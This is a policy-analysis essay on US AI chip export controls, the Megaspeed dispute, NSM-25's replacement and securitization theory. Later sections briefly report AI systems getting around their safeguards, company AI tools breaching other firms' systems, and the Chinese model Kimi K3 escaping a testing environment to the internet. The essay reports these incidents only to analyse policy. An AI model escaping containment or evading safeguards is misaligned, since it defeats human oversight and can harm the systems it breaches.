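The Trump administration's first big decision on chips nevertheless tightened export controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, would now require a licence. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. Biden's officials had allowed H20 sales to China, so Trump's policy was stricter than theirs for about three months.

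In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. The deal is hard to reconcile with a security reason for the ban, because giving Washington a share of the revenue does not make the chips less useful to China's military. Officials may have decided that the H20 was not very dangerous and that the government could take some of the revenue from its sale. The deal's legal basis was also doubtful, because the export law forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

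In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations on January 15, without first asking for public comment. It made chips scoring below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review. That limit is more than four times the score at which the 2023 rule starts to require a licence for China.

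BIS attached many conditions. A company may ship China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must show that the exports will not delay American buyers' orders, and it must list any remote users from China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips leave.

The last condition also let the government charge an import tariff. The new policy covered only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the US first. Axios describes a 25 percent tariff as what the government got in exchange for allowing the sales.

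The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published the results, according to the Associated Press story *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

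In about four months, BIS approved over 17 times as many chips for Chinese-linked companies as the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed a friendly country such as Poland through 2027. The cap would not have counted chips for specially approved companies.

However, China received less than the approvals allowed. Nvidia said it had made only "limited shipments" and had stopped sending H200s to China by mid-November, even though it still had licences. The 2022 licence requirement had survived, but BIS was now using it to set the terms of sales it had previously refused by default.

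### The trade truce and the bills in Congress

Some of the loosening was unrelated to chip performance. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by organisations on the list, which could otherwise buy through their subsidiaries. About six weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce, BIS suspended the change from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

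The administration gave up the rule as part of a bargain, which it could do because no statute required the rule. Nobody argued that these subsidiaries had become safer in those six weeks. A security justification may even make a control more likely to end up in a negotiation, because the other side values the removal of a restriction that hurts it.

Members of Congress tried to limit the president's freedom. The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, the use of data-centre chips over the internet. In mid-November 2026 senators were considering other bills, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and a third would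 press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

All of these were still proposals. If Congress passed one, the next president would need another vote in Congress to repeal it, which would be much harder than undoing any of Biden's measures. But under most of the proposals, officials would still decide individual applications.

### The slow end of the AI Diffusion Rule

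The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force long after Commerce decided not to enforce it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and Commerce did not publish a regulation repealing the rule.

Congress's auditors at GAO noticed that the web version of Commerce's press release "announced" a rescission of the rule, while the PDF version "initiated" one. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) found that the rule was still in effect. It also concluded that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had replied that it was only describing how it meant to use its discretion.

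BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was meant to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with something simpler.

The delay caused confusion about an older control, the 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. For the most powerful chips, Biden's officials had moved that requirement into the section of the regulations that set up the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licensing, some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

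BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, more than a year after the press release, told exporters that the license requirement still applied. In the meantime, any exporter who thought it didn't could have sold controlled chips to the foreign branch of a Chinese company in good faith. BIS let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

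### The dispute of November 2026

The policy changed because of a case involving Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules allowed. American investigators suspected that it was also sending restricted Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.

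Commerce had started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. But Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a step that would have bound other suppliers too.

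On November 11, 2026, Axios reported that Trump had approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and on November 5, and that Commerce had stalled each time. Axios cited six senior sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. In May, officials circulated a highly classified memo about the relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Several cabinet members then pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to act. According to one source, both men refused.

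Axios gives the most detailed account of November 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room, with the support of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, trade representative Jamieson Greer, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who backed the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, but Trump decided to go ahead. Afterwards Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

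A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

The day after Axios published this, Jensen Huang resigned. The Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) reports that he left after news of an affair with Alice Huang, by then a former Megaspeed executive. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that she had helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies. Megaspeed said it took American export law "extremely seriously".

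Bessent then made part of the dispute public, telling CNBC on November 13 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. They could not make the decision themselves, he said, because "Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

Commerce's delay is well established. Bessent described it on the record, and on November 16 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials made the broader allegation that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

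The claim that Commerce defied three clear presidential decisions is less certain. It comes from anonymous officials, several of whom plainly opposed Lutnick. One of them said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to try to change Trump's mind about the limits. If he succeeded, he was following the president's latest view rather than ignoring his orders. Trump's remark that he understood "both sides of it" fits that account better than it fits anger at being disobeyed.

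In 2022 the Treasury was the strongest opponent of chip controls inside the government, and Commerce opposed them too. Four years later a Treasury secretary led the push for tighter controls, while Commerce was still urging caution. The Treasury's institutional interests cannot explain both of its positions, so the views of individual secretaries must matter a good deal.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in the legal arrangement. Only Commerce can issue an export rule, so it could block one by doing nothing, even though four departments and apparently the president disagreed. The same arrangement had let Lutnick restrict Anthropic's models in June without interagency review. In 2022 the NSC staff chaired most of the meetings and could follow up on a decision until Commerce issued the regulation. By the time of the dispute, the NSC staff was much smaller and its head was also running the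 State Department, so it was less able to follow up.

### What the November rule does

BIS released a 132-page interim final rule ten days after the Oval Office meeting. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies almost never disclaim authorship of their own regulations. Commerce most likely wanted China and the chip industry to know who was responsible, although it may also have been giving way to colleagues who wanted the credit. The drafters probably wrote much of the text before the scandal, since ten days is very little time for a rule of that length.

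The main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips that they could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS did not fully withdraw its old position that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. BIS controlled the sale of the chips to the data centre rather than the rental itself.

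A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. If a data centre in Japan plans to rent 800 H100s to a Shanghai company, Nvidia or any other seller that knows of the plan needs a licence to supply them.

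Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. The control also applies if the operator takes on the customer after buying the chips. Chips inside a foreign-made server remain under American jurisdiction, however small their share of the server's value.

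BIS also began to require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. American-owned buyers there are exempt, but the seller must report these sales. Other provisions make it harder for factories and packaging companies to treat chips from unapproved designers as exempt from the strictest controls.

Eighteen months after Commerce disowned the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule formally removed most of it, including the worldwide licence requirement, several exemptions and the control on model weights. In their place, BIS restored the older list of countries to which exports needed a licence and added the five new ones.

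BIS kept two parts, an exemption for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for these chips. It probably needed the worldwide reach to apply the new control to a chip that travels from a Taiwanese factory to a Japanese data centre.

The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17 to get a licence. It is therefore too early to know how much Chinese computing the rule will cut off. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether past deals were legal could be challenged.

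Bessent said on November 20 that no further limits on older chips were necessary. A week earlier he had said that Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", which seems to exclude the H200, an upgraded H100. The January policy on H200 licences remained in place. Alibaba could therefore import up to 75,000 H200s that BIS had approved, if Nvidia resumed shipments. But a data centre in Japan needed a licence to buy 800 chips to rent to Alibaba.

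### The executive order and NSM-25

Biden's two presidential directives on AI no longer have legal force. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order within hours of taking office. Three days later, he told officials to end the measures Biden had taken to regulate advanced models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The 2023 order was partly a security measure because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers tell the government about their most powerful models.

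Officials wrote NSM-25 because of that order, and it outlasted the order by more than 16 months. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in a memorandum called NSPM-11. That phrase probably covers the framework of banned and high-impact uses that Biden's White House issued with NSM-25. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy on how security agencies may use AI.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new memorandum as a decisive shift towards fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said it only paid lip service to civil liberties.

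Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw more continuity than change between NSM-25 and NSPM-11. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz) points out that both memoranda make human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to test AI systems for reliability and control, get computing power and hire technical staff, all of which NSM-25 had covered in some form.

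The new policy's biggest addition came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Agencies must make sure no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

Horowitz is persuasive about the general aims, but EPIC has the better case on protections for individuals. NSM-25's framework barred agencies from specific uses of AI, such as letting it make the final decision on a person's immigration status. The public text of NSPM-11 has no comparable list. It requires agencies to obey the Constitution and existing law, which already applied to them.

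Some of the surviving policies seem to have returned because AI changed. Klare attributes the more cautious approach of June 2026 to models that got around their safeguards and to Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Trump's invitation to developers that month to share models before release resembles the voluntary testing in Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, but Trump's administration might have done the same without that precedent.

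### The same evidence for opposite policies

Both sides of the argument over export controls consistently cited China's progress in making its own chips. In December 2024, Biden's officials restricted exports of memory and chipmaking tools to slow that progress. Jensen Huang later told Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker American chips would keep it dependent on them and discourage it from developing alternatives.

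The licence figures support both Huang and his opponents. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies, so Chinese buyers evidently still preferred these chips to Huawei's. Each sale would take a customer away from a Chinese rival, which supports Huang's argument, but it would also give China computing power that its own factories could not supply.

Officials' treatment of smuggling changed just as readily. Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and promised stronger chip controls in the same press release, which suggested that better enforcement could replace limits on friendly countries. The January 2026 rule also assumed that customer checks and laboratory tests could handle diversion. In November, officials used suspicions of diversion to justify new licences for five countries. The evidence about Megaspeed had been available inside the government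 for much of that time, so the timing also depended on the scandal that made it public.

### Why some measures survived and others did not

| Measure | Legal form | Main target | Legal status in early December 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | Regulation | China | In force, with many amendments | China still cannot buy the best chips |
| October 2023 chip rule | Regulation | China, Chinese companies abroad and about 40 other countries | Largely in force | Weaker since January 2026, when BIS opened the way to H200 sales |
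| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Most of the world | Mostly rescinded on November 19, 2026 | BIS never enforced the worldwide limits |
| 2023 executive order on AI | Presidential directive | AI developers and federal agencies | Revoked on January 20, 2025 | Trump ordered an end to measures based on it |
| NSM-25 | Presidential directive | Security agencies | Rescinded on June 5, 2026 | Some of its aims continue under NSPM-11 |

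A security justification alone cannot explain this pattern, because all five measures had one to some degree. The AI Diffusion Rule is the strongest evidence against the claim that such a justification makes policy last. Its drafters gave much the same reasons as for the 2022 export controls and used the same statute, yet the next administration dropped it within four months.

Legal form explains more about how long the policies lasted. Trump ended both directives with a signature, while the three regulations remained law much longer. But that difference was mainly formal. The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for 18 months after officials had stopped enforcing it, so its supporters gained nothing from the extra time.

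Authorship seems to matter for measures that Trump's officials could present as Biden's mistakes, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule and NSM-25. The 2022 controls were also Biden's, but they built on the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei, and Republicans in Congress had complained for years that they were too weak. Repealing them would have meant disowning a policy that Trump's party considered partly its own.

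The controls tended to weaken where they were costly to industry. The H20 ban, which threatened Nvidia with billions in losses, lasted three months, and the H200 policy followed heavy lobbying by the company. But cost does not explain why the 2022 and 2023 rules survived, since they shut Nvidia's best products out of China, which had supplied about a fifth of its revenue. Nvidia won exceptions for particular chips but never got the controls repealed.

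The best explanation for which chip rules survived is whom they restricted. The surviving 2022 and 2023 rules were mostly about China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which did not survive, also limited sales to Poland, India and Israel, friendly countries whose governments could complain to Washington. The November 2026 rule fits this explanation too, because it dropped the worldwide caps and kept the parts that help keep chips from Chinese companies. Timing probably contributed, since companies had been complying with the older rules for more than a year when Trump took office, but nobody had yet reorganised a business around the AI Diffusion Rule's main limits.

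Security arguments therefore seem to protect a policy when they concern a rival that both parties distrust, and much less when they concern allies or the government's own use of AI. Even then, they do more to keep controls in place than to keep them strict. Trump opened the way to H200 sales and suffered little visible political damage for most of a year, although a president who relaxed such controls had been expected to suffer for looking weak. That changed when the suspected diversion of chips became a story about a spy and a famous executive.

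These conclusions come from five measures and a single change of president, so they could easily be wrong about the next change. Patashnik's theory implies that the controls' survival depends partly on who has come to rely on them. By 2026 some think tanks and advocacy groups were campaigning to keep the controls. That was more support than the controls had in 2022, but far less than the commitment airlines made to deregulation. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who wrote the other half of the article with Horowitz, wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law because Trump's memorandum is as easy for a successor to cancel as Biden's was.

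## Which AI risks a security approach covers and which it leaves out

American officials have used security powers mostly against AI dangers that involve an enemy, such as a rival army, a hacker or a terrorist with a biological weapon. They have done less about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and little about lost jobs or about discrimination outside the government's own use of AI. The security justification explains part of this pattern, and the Trump administration's dislike of regulating AI companies explains much of the rest.

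### How a danger becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation. If an audience accepts this description, the speaker can take steps that the audience would otherwise have rejected, such as acting in secret or bypassing normal procedures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the theory to the United States and stress that a speaker can succeed by convincing the audience even if the threat is not real.

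For the chip controls, the speakers were the NSC staff, who wanted to protect American military superiority. Their audience was other officials, including sceptics at the Treasury and Commerce departments, and finally President Biden. Sullivan explained the new aim publicly in September 2022, after Biden had approved the plan, so the decision did not depend on whether voters accepted it. The exceptional step was to presume denial of export licences for advanced AI chips to every Chinese buyer, civilian or military.

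The theory describes that internal argument well. Treasury officials were never fully persuaded, but the NSC staff needed to persuade only the president. The theory fits the exceptional measures less well, because officials broke no rules in 2022 and declared no emergency. Congress had already exempted export controls from public comment and most court review, so what would be a departure from normal procedure under the theory was routine for BIS. A defender of the theory could reasonably answer that Congress had accepted the security argument long before, when it wrote the exemption into export law, although Congress had not then considered keeping a class of commercial chips from a whole country.

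Later scholars separated threats from risks, a distinction that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adopt. Officials who describe a threat point to an enemy and justify secrecy or emergency action, while those who describe a risk point to conditions that could cause harm and justify precautions, such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh a harm against other things they want. The chip controls responded to a threat, while testing a new model for dangerous abilities is closer to managing a risk. Several harms people fear from AI are hard to present as threats because they have no enemy behind them.

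### Two studies of official language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 documents and statements from American government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "militarization" and "regulation", and counted how often each label appeared, both alone and alongside other labels.

Researchers found a sharp contrast between the 2019 interim report of NSCAI, the congressional AI commission, and Biden's 2023 executive order. Militarization made up 10.67 percent of the labels in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while regulation made up 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Scientists and technical groups more often said that humanity as a whole, rather than the United States, needed protection.

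Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that defence bodies tend to look for adversaries, while civilian departments tend to manage risks. This is plausible, but the difference could also reflect who was president, since the commission reported during Trump's first term and Biden issued the order. The researchers raise this possibility and say they had too few documents to settle it. Some of the counts also reflect the choice of documents. Militarization made up 43.7 percent of the labels in a Congressional Research Service report, but that report was about AI and national security.

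The study cites neither the chip regulations nor NSM-25, so it is better evidence of how officials talk about AI than of how they make binding policy. The researchers' employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded it and has a professional interest in dangers to humanity as a whole.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang used software that moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together, then scored each pair of terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

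The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts, with a score of 0.52, and "robustness" in the American texts, at 0.38. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, with the Europeans certifying products, the Americans trying to make systems reliable, and the Chinese government protecting social order.

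The American result is based on very little text. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, and a single use of a word can fall inside up to 15 overlapping windows, so the link between "robustness" and "safety" may come from one sentence. The European result is much firmer because "health" appears in 975 windows. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts may not match what officials do in practice. One of their American texts was Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked during the period they studied.

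In the same analysis, the most influential terms in the American texts, meaning those linked to other well-connected terms, included education, employment, finance, justice and health. So American officials did write about everyday uses of AI. If the policies that lasted are narrower, that is because of the officials and legal powers that produced them, rather than a general American habit of seeing AI as a military matter.

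### Risks with an enemy and risks without one

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is a good baseline because its opening section lists many kinds of harm, including fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, worker displacement, weaker competition and risks to national security. Security agencies are equipped to deal with only some of these.

| Risk | Fit with a security approach | Reason |
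|---|---|---|
| Foreign military use | Good | Officials can name a rival and withhold chips from it |
| Cyberattack | Good | Security agencies already defend networks against attackers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Good | Government scientists have secret knowledge that testers need |
| Loss of control over AI | Partial | The damage could be severe, but the cause may be an American company's mistake |
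| Discrimination | Poor | The people responsible are usually domestic employers, lenders or agencies |
| Job loss | Poor | There is no attacker, and the remedies are matters such as training and benefits |
| Concentration of power | Poor | Security agencies may themselves gain the power |

Loss of control means an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and they cannot easily stop it. Governments have a reason to take this seriously because they want to keep their monopoly on force, which an uncontrollable system could threaten as much as a foreign army could. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that rival states might even come to share this motive.

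At the end of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A few days later, the White House finished designing voluntary tests of how well advanced models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Hacking skill is relevant to loss of control because a model that cannot break into a computer is easier to contain. But the tests don't show whether a model will break into a system without being told to, or whether its developer would notice. NSM-25 had gone further by calling for the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could carry out malicious actions on their own.

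Nobody outside the process can check how much the new tests cover. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework. The same month, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that the most advanced models were exposing the limits of existing tests and of American governance.

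A case from August 2026 shows how policymakers can treat a general problem as a Chinese one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department how it would keep future Chinese models from causing similar incidents. The question was natural given his committee's remit. But American companies had disclosed breaches by their own tools weeks earlier, and the behaviour that worried him could appear in a model from any country.

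Security agencies are awkwardly placed to address concentration of power. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may use security arguments to expand their own power without good reason. People who fear that AI will give a few people too much control will not be reassured by a remedy that an intelligence official decides in secret.

The rules that accompanied NSM-25 were the main exception to the pattern in the table, because they required security agencies to check their own AI systems for bias. Officials can therefore address discrimination in a security document when the government itself uses the AI.

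### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NSM-25 had made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for testing. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre would also look for harmful foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists other duties, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international AI standards.

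The centre therefore took on tasks in economic and geopolitical competition, while losing the word "safety" and some of the breadth that came with it. The word "demonstrable" also mattered because in 2025 an official could have dismissed loss of control as only a prediction. That became harder after the breaches of July 2026.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. According to FedScoop, the main role looked more or less the same. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also saw the core mission continuing.

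The events of the next year support those who saw continuity in testing for security risks. The institute is part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under Biden, it had set up a taskforce called TRAINS with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce kept growing under the institute's new name and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

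The clearest evidence that Carvao was right about accountability came a year later. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. In July the centre and its British counterpart still released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had told it to study in a 2025 plan. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

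The centre was also short of leaders and money. Its new director, Collin Burns, left four days after starting in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST then became acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its main task, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is still to be the industry's contact point for testing and joint research.

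Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, moved the most important decision to the director of the NSA, who uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers are invited to share these models with the government for up to 30 days. NIST is only one of the bodies that the agencies had to consult when designing the system.

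The order is narrower than NSM-25 even on weapons. Under its wording, a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The centre could still test that model under its own agreements with companies, but the new system would not require anyone to examine it.

In October Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar". The White House also planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to its science adviser and its cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the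 centre more influence and perhaps more money.

The change is hard to blame on security thinking alone. In May 2025 Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", and the administration had already revoked the Biden order that named discrimination and displaced workers as concerns. A president who opposed AI regulation would probably have dropped those subjects anyway. The security justification then helped determine which parts of the institute's work survived.

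### The case that security thinking distorts AI policy

Critics also argue that the security approach makes the policies it does produce worse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, for example, warn that officials who think of AI as a weapon in a contest with China have a reason to build it faster and with less care. They note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Trump's June 2026 security memorandum also pressed agencies to adopt AI more quickly (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

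The memorandum supports the critics on the government's own use of AI. It is less clear that security officials set the pace for the companies, which would compete for customers and investors anyway. The approval of H200 sales is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a government obsessed with the race, since it let China buy more computing power.

A related complaint is that secrecy favours large firms. The June order lets officials and AI developers choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A small company that wants early access, perhaps to fix flaws in its own software, cannot know how to qualify. When the White House finished its tests in August, it invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI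 and Google, to discuss them.

But access has not protected large firms such as Nvidia and Anthropic from security officials. Companies seem to have gained more from the administration's opposition to regulation. Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order he eventually signed as scaled back.

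Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, make the most detailed case about military safety. They explain that in nuclear engineering and other dangerous fields, engineers measure how likely a system is to kill people, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much risk society will accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a far lower target for designers. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let others choose the limit.

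Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set the limits on acceptable AI risk themselves because nobody else has. They say these groups have used a supposed arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail older safety standards. They add that the damage could spread, because military engineering standards often influence civilian ones.

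Their argument rests on the history of safety engineering and on how AI developers use its vocabulary, so it gives good reasons to expect lower standards but doesn't measure how often military AI fails. They also doubted in 2025 that AI performed well enough to be worth the risk. That doubt looks weaker now for cyber operations, where officials worry that models are too capable. But a very capable system can still fail in ways its users cannot predict, so the case for a limit on failures applies to capable systems too.

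Anthropic wanted limits on military use that the Pentagon would not accept. This is the opposite of developers pushing the armed forces towards lower standards. But the dispute supports the complaint about democracy, because a company and a government department argued over what military AI should be allowed to do, and Congress did not settle the question.

The critics' last main concern is cooperation with China. Nathan Sears, whose research Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, studied earlier attempts to make governments treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. He concluded that these attempts failed mainly because rivalry led the great powers to put their own security first. The chip controls gave Beijing a grievance, but they did not make talks impossible, since the Geneva meeting on AI risks took place while they were in force. It is hard to know whether the talks would have achieved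 more without the controls. Guo and Zhang's study suggests another obstacle, which is that officials who agree on "safety" may mean different things by it.

National measures can also help other countries without an international agreement. If Washington makes companies screen models for help with biological weapons, people everywhere are safer. Better protection for model weights also keeps them from terrorists, even if officials only want to keep them from China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to biological weapons, which states first gave up for their own security and only later banned by treaty. They think the effect of a security approach depends on the danger officials have in mind, since fear of a pathogen encourages measures that protect everyone, while fear of losing to China encourages each side to hurry.

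### What security agencies add

Supporters of the security approach argue that it brings money, secret expertise and legal power to problems that civilian agencies could not handle alone. The evidence that it brings money is weak. Defence agencies have large budgets, but CAISI still has only $10 million a year, even though its mission now centres on national security.

The argument about expertise is much better. Only people with access to classified information can check a model's advice on nuclear weapons, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone outside government. Even people who want more openness accept this. Republican Senator Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

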